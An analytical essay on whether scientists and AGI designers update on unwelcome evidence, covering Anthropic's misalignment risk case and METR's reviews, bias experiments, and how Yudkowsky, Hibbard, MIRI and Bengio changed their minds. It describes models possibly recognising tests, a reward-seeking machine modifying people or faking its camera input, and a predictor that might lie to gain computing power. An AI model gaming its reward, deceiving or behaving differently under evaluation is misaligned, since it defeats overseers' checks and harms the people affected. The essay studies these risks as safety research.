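Goertzel could not find his critics' argument set out in one place, but by 2026 at least one company had set out its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presented its case about misalignment as a series of numbered claims. It claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that the misalignment the company knew about was likely to do little harm, and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour undetected. The report also listed ways the argument might fail, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

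Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. In its previous assessment, in February, it had called the risk "very low", the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

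Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

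A model may pose little risk because it is probably aligned or because it is probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. The difference matters a great deal, even if both reasons lead to the same estimate today. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and capable enough to cause one. One analyst puts the chance of misalignment at 20% and the chance of sufficient capability at 1%. Another puts them at 0.4% and 50%. Both estimate the risk at 0.2%. If a later model is certainly capable enough and nothing else has changed, the first analyst's estimate rises to 20% and the second's only to 0.4%. A company that relies on the second analysis when the first is correct will wrongly credit alignment for today's low risk and underestimate the risk as its models improve.

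In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's case, an earlier report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release of the model in question, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

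## Does scientific training protect against this?

Scientists learn to look for errors and to expect criticism, so they might be better than students or voters at accepting a finding they dislike. Most AGI designers weigh evidence for a living, unlike most participants in the experiments on motivated reasoning. The same is true of the Anthropic researchers who wrote the case for the safety of their own models and the METR researchers who reviewed it.

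### Reviewing an unwelcome result

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to referee a short manuscript. Behaviourists thought that rewarding children was a good way to change their behaviour. Some other psychologists had begun to argue that rewarding a child for an activity can reduce the child's interest in it, which behaviourists mostly denied.

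The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles until the rewards stopped. Mahoney gave every reviewer the same introduction and method but varied the results. In one version, the rewarded children ended up more interested in the puzzles than children who had simply played with them. In another, he switched the labels on two curves in the graph, so the rewarded children ended up less interested. Other reviewers received either no results or ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side.

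Mahoney received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6:

| What the reviewers read | Quality of method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
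| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Mahoney included the error in the last column by accident. The manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who liked the results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who disliked them.

As in the death penalty experiment, prior beliefs may justify part of the difference in ratings. But the mistake was in both versions, and most of the reviewers who liked the results did not point it out, even though their job was to find errors. The same kind of uneven scrutiny moved the imaginary designer's odds from 9 to 1 to 72 to 1.

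The evidence is thin, however. Each version had only 12 to 14 reviewers, and the pattern reversed in the two groups with mixed results, where those who read the unwelcome discussion noticed the error less often. Reviewers also barely agreed in their ratings of the method. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they expected about 0.69, but the actual figure was 0.03.

Reviewers can judge papers unevenly even when they have no favoured theory to defend. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the science editors' association EASE, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the study had found a difference between treatments. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. The trial shows that a reviewer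 can be too easy on a paper without being attached to its conclusion. A preference for clear findings can't explain Mahoney's main result, though, because both of his versions reported a clear effect. The preference may also be smaller than these experiments suggest, since Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports that a later study found it to be real but not huge.

### Parapsychologists and their sceptics

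Mahoney tested only one side of the dispute, but Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested both sides of a more bitter one. He first found that advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when they agreed with the conclusions, especially if their beliefs were strong. He then tested practising scientists who disagreed about telepathy.

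*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013), a blog post on parapsychology, gives the details of Koehler's study. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. They assessed an invented experiment in which one person tries to send an image telepathically to another. Koehler varied whether the experiment seemed to find telepathy and how good its precautions were, such as how the experimenters kept the sender and receiver apart and whether the judges knew the right answers.

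Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The sceptics did so somewhat more, though the difference could have been due to chance. Prior beliefs could again justify some of this preference. Even so, a critic of an AGI design can't claim to be neutral just because he doubts it.

In their written comments, by contrast, sceptics criticised the well-run studies less than the badly run ones, while parapsychologists criticised both equally. Ersby suggests that a sceptic who had given an unwelcome study a low mark may have been unable to justify the mark in detail. That would fit Kunda's view that people need reasons for what they want to believe, although these sceptics kept their low marks without such reasons.

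One remedy is to ask for criticism before anybody knows the result. Kekecs (2023) did this when repeating a well-known experiment that had seemed to show that people can sense the future. A panel of 15 believers in psychic phenomena and 14 sceptics rated the planned method and suggested improvements. A panel member who had approved the method in advance would find it harder to dismiss it as flawed after seeing the result.

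### Experts in reasoning

If any academic training protects people from bad reasoning in general, training in philosophy should. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 other academics. Most of the philosophers already knew the puzzles used in the study.

In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person or, in another version, by pushing a hiker into its path. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 24% of participants judged the two acts morally equal if they read about the diversion first, but 45% did if they read about the push first. The order should not matter, yet it affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Across this puzzle and a close variant,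 26% of philosophy professors who specialised in ethics judged the acts equal in the first order and 56% in the second.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. Participants could save 200 of 800 people for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, but 32% did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took almost twice as long to answer, but order and wording affected their answers just as much.

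These results count against the idea that people who know about a bias can avoid it by thinking carefully. They aren't a case of motivated reasoning, because nobody has a stake in which puzzle comes first. But the study also found a hint of something closer to rationalisation. In a variant of the pushing puzzle, the hiker falls through a trapdoor instead. Among philosophers who had read the trapdoor version, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing it at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Other academics showed no detectable shift of this kind.

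Philosophers may therefore be more inclined to adjust their general principles to fit the judgments they have just made. But an earlier study by the same pair found that the order of the cases changed philosophers' support for a different principle, and this larger study did not replicate that result.

### Does science wait for funerals?

Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and the next generation grows up used to it, not because the opponents change their minds. If he was right, a critic of an AGI design would probably have more success persuading the designer's students than the designer.

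In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas. They compared the ages of British scientists with whether they had accepted evolution by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that tests have found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas.

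They point out, however, that scientists have a lot to lose by resisting an idea as powerful as Darwin's. In everyday science the evidence is less overwhelming, so leading figures have more influence over what happens. Arguments about AGI designs are more like everyday science, since neither side has evidence as strong as the evidence for evolution.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked at ordinary biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using a program that measures how similar papers are in subject, they picked out 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

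After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The increase was greatest among influential papers, with the number in the most cited 1% of the literature rising by about 38%. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star's work.

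This sounds like Planck's saying, but the study didn't measure what the stars believed, and several of its findings fit the saying badly. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, so they were not rivals whom the star had refused to hear. Their papers used newer ideas from elsewhere to work on the same central questions, and generally didn't overturn the field's earlier conclusions.

The stars' position in the field may explain the pattern better than stubbornness does. Researchers may avoid a subject that one famous person dominates, even if that person would willingly change their mind. The increase was about 13% in fields whose star had been cited more than most of the other stars, and under 4% in the rest. Few stars could have shut people out directly, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 had sat on the main government funding panels and three had edited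 journals.

The star's collaborators may have had more power. Where several of them had sat on funding panels, there was no sign of an increase, although this comparison covers relatively few fields and could reflect other differences between those fields.

An AGI designer who runs a laboratory has more direct power than most of these stars had, because he controls its hiring and its computers. If the laboratory drops his design after he leaves, he may have been blocking a better idea out of pride, or his staff may never have thought it worth proposing one while he was in charge. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where research depends on very expensive shared equipment. Training the largest AI models is more like particle physics than like the work of a small biology laboratory.

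### Beliefs before and after

Testing whether scientists change their minds requires asking them before and after the evidence arrives. The replication crisis in psychology made this possible because large teams were repeating famous experiments. Across three of the biggest projects, only 55% of 51 findings replicated.

In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) recruited psychologists before some of these results were public. Each read about three published experiments and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. A year or more later, they read the replication results and answered again. The analysis covered 1,096 people, from graduate students to senior academics.

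McDiarmid could then calculate how far each person ought to have moved. He gives the example of a psychologist who thinks an effect is about 0.25, meaning that the averages of two groups differ by a quarter of the usual spread between individuals. Her uncertainty about this figure is 0.145, which makes her 85% sure that the effect is above 0.1, the threshold for a trivial one. The replication then reports an effect of 0.05, with an uncertainty of 0.05. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty, which is about 48 for her own estimate and 400 for the replication:

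new estimate = (48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / 448 ≈ 0.07

The new estimate is also more precise, and the probability that the effect is above 0.1 falls to 27%. A likelihood ratio of about 1/15 would produce the same drop.

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, by about as much as they had predicted but by less than the calculation required. They fell short whether the replication should have made them more confident or less, which suggests general caution more than a wish to protect favourite findings. Gelpí's participants had shown similar caution about invented diseases. The calculation also assumes complete trust in the replication, so someone with reasonable doubts about it should change their beliefs less.

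McDiarmid also tested directly for motivated reasoning. Some of the psychologists, chosen at random, rated the replication's method before they knew the result and again afterwards. They did not become more critical of the method when the result went against them. Psychologists who had said they wanted a finding to replicate were no slower to give it up. Those who scored higher on a test of intellectual humility changed their views slightly more than others.

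This is the best evidence that scientists can respond fairly to unwelcome results, and it seems to conflict with Mahoney and Koehler. The difference may be that McDiarmid's psychologists had less at stake. They were mostly judging other people's experiments, assigned to them from a list, and few are likely to have built a career on those experiments. Another 482 people took part at the start but did not accept the invitation to return, so we don't know how they reacted to the replications.

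Scientists can also give up a belief too easily. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons (2019) followed 214 researchers who were running replications. The researchers stated their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing everyone else's. They changed their beliefs more than the data justified. If a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the effect collapsed, almost regardless of how large an effect they had measured. A designer who abandons an approach after one bad test is therefore not necessarily reasoning better than one who carries on.

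### Doubts that stay private

McDiarmid's participants told a researcher what they thought, which is much easier than announcing that one's own published work is wrong. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) point out that scientists usually leave such corrections to reviewers, critics and other laboratories. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, they invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own findings and explain why.

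The project published 13 such statements. Some of the psychologists had found a mistake in their methods. Others had drawn conclusions that their data did not support, or had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. A survey of researchers in several disciplines suggested that losing confidence in one's own findings is common but rarely made public. The 13 psychologists were volunteers, so their statements can't show what usually leads scientists to doubt their own work.

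If the survey is right, a critic learns very little from a designer's silence. Suppose that 40% of designers privately doubt their design and that one in ten of the doubters says so. The chance that a silent designer has doubts is still 37.5%. Critics who assume that silent designers are being stubborn may be trying to persuade people who already agree with them.

### Two theories of consciousness

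In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and fix their predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium used this method to test two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a particular kind of highly connected structure, which its advocates expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain.

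Advocates of both theories worked with neutral researchers to design the experiment and agreed beforehand how they would interpret the possible results. The researchers then showed pictures to 256 people for varying lengths of time while recording their brain activity with scanners and, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

Tononi's side predicted that areas at the back of the brain would carry information about a picture and stay synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was visible. Dehaene's side predicted that the front of the brain would carry information about the picture, with bursts of activity when it appeared and when it vanished.

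Each side was partly right. Activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the picture, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. The front of the brain carried information about some features of the pictures but little about others, and the burst when a picture vanished was mostly missing. The consortium concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories.

Neither side gave up its theory. The advocates emphasised their successful predictions and blamed some of the failures on the limits of the experiment. The argument also became more hostile. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the predictions tested in the experiment did not really follow from the theory's central claims.

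That complaint helps to explain how an advocate could see a prediction fail and reasonably keep his theory. Suppose he is 80% sure of the theory and thinks the prediction will succeed 70% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. When the prediction fails, the likelihood ratio is 30/60, or 1/2, and his confidence should fall only to 67%. If he had said beforehand that a true theory would pass 95% of the time, the same failure should lower it to 25%. An advocate who settles on these figures after seeing the result can choose the ones that reduce his confidence least. The agreement could also have required advocates to state such figures in advance, and the consortium itself called for a more quantitative way of testing theories.

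### Judging a machine that nobody has built

Across these studies, scientists were biased despite their training, but they still responded to evidence. They rated studies lower when the results were unwelcome, much as the students in the death penalty experiment showed biased assimilation. They changed their minds most clearly when the claim was precise, there was a lot of new data, and someone else had produced the result.

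A designer judging his own AGI design usually has none of these advantages. He is more like the advocates of the two theories of consciousness, who were also defending ideas they had built careers on, though they at least had an experiment to argue about. He also resembles the philosophers, who never find out that they gave the wrong answer about the boxcar, since he may not find out that he was wrong about a powerful machine until it is running. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias where reflection failed, but such training requires cases with known answers.

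Suppose a designer is 90% confident that his design is safe and a critic is 10% confident. A test that 95% of safe designs pass and 95% of flawed designs fail would settle most of the argument. A pass would raise the critic's confidence to 68%, and a failure would lower the designer's to 32%, so one of them would have to change sides.

Tests on a weak prototype provide little evidence of safety, because a flawed design may behave well until it becomes powerful. If 95% of safe prototypes and 90% of flawed ones pass a test, each pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. A designer who starts out 90% confident that the design is safe should be 94% confident after ten passes in a row, and a critic who starts at 10% should reach 16%, even if the tests are independent. Both have updated correctly, but they disagree almost as much as before. Forecasters who tried adversarial collaboration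 on AI risk faced the same difficulty, since the events they disagreed about had not happened yet.

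## What happened when AGI researchers did change their minds?

A few AGI researchers have given up a design or a research programme, even though nobody had built the powerful machine that would have proved them wrong. Three people and one institute left enough of a record to examine what they believed, what changed their minds, how long it took, and whether they changed their plans as well as their beliefs. They are not a representative sample, because researchers who consider an objection and carry on seldom write about it.

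### Yudkowsky, 1996 to 2002

Before he criticised other people's designs, Yudkowsky wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, and he didn't much mind how. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins to do this. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI said its founders had assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, safety work would be pointless, because any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it.

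In two 2008 essays, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind. Around 2000 he began to study how to give a machine a morality. By 2001 he was calling this work a contingency plan in case there was no true morality for the machine to discover. The plan gave him a line of retreat, because he now knew what he would do if his old belief proved false. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, without feeling that everything was lost.

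His strategy hardly changed, even though he had worked it out on the assumption that AI could not be dangerous and had now dropped that assumption. He did give up a 1999 idea for an open-source AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But he still favoured sharing all research openly, and he still wanted the institute to start writing code as soon as it had the money. When he thought about the risks, he went back over his old arguments that governments cannot successfully ban a technology.

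In late 2002, a new understanding of optimisation led him to reconsider what his 1997 proposals would have done, and he concluded that they would have killed everyone. He also saw that he had carefully avoided any real change to his plans for six years, and he stopped doing so.

Yudkowsky blames the delay partly on having revised his view in small steps. This let him repair the argument for his strategy each time and keep the basic idea, and he was never shocked enough to see a need to rethink everything. He concluded that admitting one huge mistake is far more efficient than admitting many little ones.

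This is odd at first sight, because under Bayes' rule several weak findings should move a person exactly as far as one strong finding of the same total strength. Suppose a designer gives odds of 9 to 1 that his plan is sound. He then meets either one finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/32 or five independent findings with a ratio of 1/2 each. Either way, he should end at 9 to 32, or 22%. But suppose that after each setback he thinks of an adjustment that multiplies his odds by 3/2. Then he ends with:

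one large setback: 9 × 1/32 × 3/2 ≈ 0.42

five small setbacks: 9 × (1/2 × 3/2)⁵ ≈ 2.1

His confidence is 30% in the first case and 68% in the second, so he would probably drop the plan after one large shock and keep it after five small ones. The error comes from the unjustified repairs, since someone who revised his view in small steps without making them would end up with the right level of confidence.

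Yudkowsky's history supports only part of his conclusion. The contingency plan let him work on machine morality full-time, and he says this focus was all that mattered in the end. Without a gentle way to approach the question, he might have refused to consider it. We can't tell from his case alone whether he could have made one large admission in 2001.

Yudkowsky also blames status. Other AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who said they would write some once they had funding. A researcher who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost standing immediately. Yudkowsky thinks this was most of what held him back, both because he feared other people's reactions and because he had absorbed the same attitude himself. He says he had also never felt, at gut level, that the project could end in disaster. He suspects that other AGI researchers can easily imagine losing to a rival but struggle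 to imagine killing everyone by mistake.

Some readers disagreed in the comments on the second essay (Yudkowsky, 2008). Goertzel pointed out that trying to understand a problem before building anything is theoretical research, which many academics in AI do. If so, the loss of status may have been specific to the small circle of people hoping to build AGI soon. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the new strategy because he thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would miss important things and take so long that others would build AGI first. Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a separate module, so working on it was already a way of working on AGI.

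Yudkowsky wrote his account from memory six years later, to teach readers how to reason. Other documents confirm the outline. MIRI dates its turn towards safety to about 2003, and by 2006 Yudkowsky was telling Hibbard that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, his own text of 2001. We have only his word for why he changed his mind. In 2008 he still intended to build an AGI, once he understood how to make it safe.

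### Hibbard, 2001 to 2012

Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, heard the objection to his 2001 proposal well before Yudkowsky published it. In May 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that a happiness drug or vast numbers of microscopic mannequins would satisfy a machine of this kind. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that intelligence is essentially a model of the world for predicting long-term effects.

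They argued again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter. Hibbard protested that it used his 2001 idea and ignored his later ones. Yudkowsky (2006) explained that the editors wanted him to quote named people. He said others had made the same mistake, but mostly in conversation or emails, whereas Hibbard had published it in a journal. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response, and admitted that he had spent some years making a similar mistake.

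In his answer, Hibbard (2006) repudiated hard-wiring the machine's ability to recognise humans and their emotions. He did so because he thought people might one day choose to take other physical forms, and a machine that kept learning would still recognise them as human. The smiley faces were not his reason. He still wanted to use reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by reward, and to reward long-term human happiness.

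He also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the idea, in which the machine recognises people and their feelings as accurately as any human does. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it has no reason to kill unhappy people. It gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and it averages across people, so it gains nothing by creating more of them. He wrote that the best response would be a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must produce an unfriendly machine. The request was fair, but Yudkowsky thought the problem was already general and saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

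Hibbard published his redesign five years later, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The paper addresses self-delusion, in which a machine interferes with its own observations instead of changing the world. For example, a machine rewarded when its camera shows smiling people could hold a photograph in front of the lens. Hibbard proposed that the machine's utility function, the measure of success it tries to maximise, should depend on a model of the world that the machine has learned. A photograph on the lens would not make anyone happier in that model. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared this with his own mind. He cares whether other people are happy, judges this from his mental model of them, and does not confuse them with characters in a film.

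Hibbard presented the redesign as a development of his earlier work, and cited a 2008 version of the happiness proposal as a forerunner. He admitted the error separately, in a one-page note of September 2012, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that his machine would have maximised its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey with describing it. He still said that the smiley-face argument was wrong, and added that it was now "moot".

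So he conceded the main point, that a machine built to his plan would not have done what he intended, and the general reason, that it would have found an easier way to earn its reward. But he never accepted that it would mistake a picture for a person. The distinction matters to an engineer because better recognition would prevent that mistake but would not stop a machine from altering people it recognises correctly.

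The happiness drug, by contrast, is very close to the error Hibbard admitted in 2012, because a machine that drugs people is modifying them so that they are easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky had raised it nine years earlier, and the note does not credit him. Perhaps Hibbard found it easier to accept the point from people who had not ridiculed him. Or he may have been waiting for the general argument he had asked for in 2006 and found it in Hutter and Dewey, although Hutter's book had already been out for a year when he asked.

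The redesign solved part of the problem. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that a machine has no reason to delude itself directly if it values only the state of the world in its model. But if the machine must also learn what to value, it may skew the evidence it learns from towards values that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard said privately that his functions were different in spirit from the ones analysed in the paper.

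### MIRI, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, after more than a decade of work on AI safety, Yudkowsky's institute began a new research programme to find a way of building AI that people could understand and steer. The researchers hoped to do without gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn. In December 2019 they still felt they were making steady progress, though the concrete results had disappointed them.

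A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AGI.

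Soares and Yudkowsky changed their plans when they announced that they had changed their minds. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old programme, and others started on different experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky told their donors all this, though scientists seldom announce that they have lost confidence in their own work. It probably helped that their institute had already received over $6 million that year. The institute decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser, and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

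The institute had kept most of the research secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the work had failed or which of Soares's three explanations was right.

The institute's leaders also said that their disappointment had not made them any less pessimistic about other people's approaches. The failure should have changed their view only slightly, even though it suggested that they may have used a bad theory to reject everyone else's work as well as to guide their own. Suppose they thought there was an 80% chance that they were good judges of research, and that a rival approach had a 5% chance of working if they were good judges and a 30% chance if they were poor ones. The rival's overall chance of working would then be 10%. Suppose also that good judges would have seen a project like theirs fail 70% of the time, and poor judges 95% of the time. After the failure, the chance that they were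 poor judges rises from 20% to 25%, and the rival's chance rises only to 11%. The failure was also some evidence that the whole problem is hard, which would push the figure back down.

The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Then the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AGI seem closer, and politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the institute's top priority had become public communication and policy, aimed at an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. At least one staff member disagreed and thought the institute was still best at research.

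MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the 2024 account that if an old MIRI belief turns out to be wrong, the institute should ditch it. MIRI has dropped several strategies since 2000, but since about 2003 it has kept the belief that a machine smarter than people will not be good by default. One reader of Bourgon's account worried that MIRI was too sure of its basic way of thinking about the problem, and was concluding from its own lack of progress that nobody could make any. Soares and Yudkowsky could see that a research programme was going slowly, but they have had no comparable test of their belief about smarter-than-human machines, because those machines do not exist yet.

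### Bengio, 2019 to 2023

Yoshua Bengio had worked on neural networks since 1986. In 2019 he read an advance copy of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from theirs. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for him and his career. He kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, and felt good about the work.

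He had reasons at the time. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would enjoy great benefits long before then. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently, so he thought safeguards would be hard to design in advance.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two it had impressed him. He could see how it might gain some of the reasoning ability it lacked, because he had been working on a method that might supply it. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. During the winter and spring he grew more worried, signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and began reading more about AI safety. He concluded that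 nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

This time Bengio changed his plans too, turning his research to safety and later founding LawZero. About four years had passed since he read Russell's book, but only a few months since ChatGPT. He describes a slow shift over those months, with no single moment of conversion, so he is a counterexample to the idea that gradual revision helps people keep their plans. Perhaps it does so only when they have time to repair their argument between shocks.

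Bengio's own explanation is about identity. He wrote the essay partly because a BBC headline had misquoted him as feeling "lost" over his life's work. He had actually said that the change is emotionally hard for people who have built a career and an identity around bringing something good to the world. He argued that most people want to see themselves as good, so if their work might be terribly destructive, they are tempted to brush the thought aside or find a comforting argument. When discussing the leading AI companies with Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*, he said that people don't even allow certain thoughts to arise if those thoughts threaten who they think they are, and that he had been the same.

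A simpler explanation, which also fits much of the record, is that Bengio was wrong about timing in 2019, like most of his colleagues, and corrected himself when the evidence came in. Suppose that in 2019 he saw a 2% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and that by 2023 he saw a 90% chance. If he thought throughout that such a machine had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, his estimate of the risk within 20 years would have risen from 0.2% to 9%. That would have given him good reason to change his work, even if he found Russell's argument no more convincing than before.

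Bengio has since become harder on himself. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far away. People, including one of his own students, had exposed him to the arguments for more than a decade, and he thinks he ignored them because he wanted to feel good about his work. He insisted that money had nothing to do with it. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reminded him that he had apparently called such worries "ridiculous" in 2019, Bengio thought he had probably been talking about the scenario in the *Terminator* films.

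In November 2026 he told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier, and that he had concentrated on the good side of his work. These later statements may be more honest than the 2023 essay, or hindsight may have simplified his memory. People can fluently give the wrong reasons for their choices, as the experiment with the swapped photographs showed.

### Scientist AI

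Bengio now has his own design to defend, which he calls Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world without having goals in it.

Today's language models first learn to predict what a person would write next, and then receive rewards for answers that people like. Bengio thinks that both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. His design changes the training data by having engineers label most of the text as things somebody said, and a much smaller part, such as computer-checked proofs and program output, as facts. The network must then explain why people said what they did by estimating which statements about the world are true. If the text contains many claims that the Earth is flat, the network can still give that statement a low probability, because a better explanation is that some people hold a false belief. After training, a user can ask whether a statement is true and get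 back a probability.

Companies could use this predictor as a guardrail. Whenever an AI agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if the figure was too high.

A predictor could still be dangerous if training taught it to care how its predictions turn out. It might lie to get more computing power, or make the world simpler so that its forecasts came true. Bengio therefore wants to judge the network only on how well it explains data from the past. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let Q be a predictor, and let σ be any transformation, from a set C, that shuffles the consequences of its predictions. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

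Q = σQ for every σ in C

A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), so the shuffling does not change a predictor's score. The ideal Bayesian predictor satisfies the definition. A real network only approximates that ideal, so the safety argument also needs an assumption about which imperfect predictors the training is likely to produce. The paper's argument for this assumption is that what happens after deployment gives no direct training signal for selecting dangerous predictors, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

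One critic argues in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* that Bengio's plan would fall short in both theory and practice, and that even if it succeeded, it would have the same alignment failures as an AI agent. The critic also finds it hard to see how a machine could predict the world without modelling itself.

An older worry is that a machine that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, and then take that action. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* groups an early version of Bengio's idea with earlier proposals for "oracle" and "tool" AI. When Wiblin raised the worry, Bengio said that turning the predictor into an agent was now part of the plan.

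Bengio changed his emphasis more than his plan, though the change looks like a retreat. In his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he called "non-agentic" the crucial word in his proposal. A year later he was designing an agentic version, because the world is demanding agents, and he conceded that he could have explained the idea better. But he had already said in the 2025 talk that non-agentic systems could be building blocks for safe agents, and the abstract of his 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also calls the system a building block. So it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing the agentic version to escape an objection.

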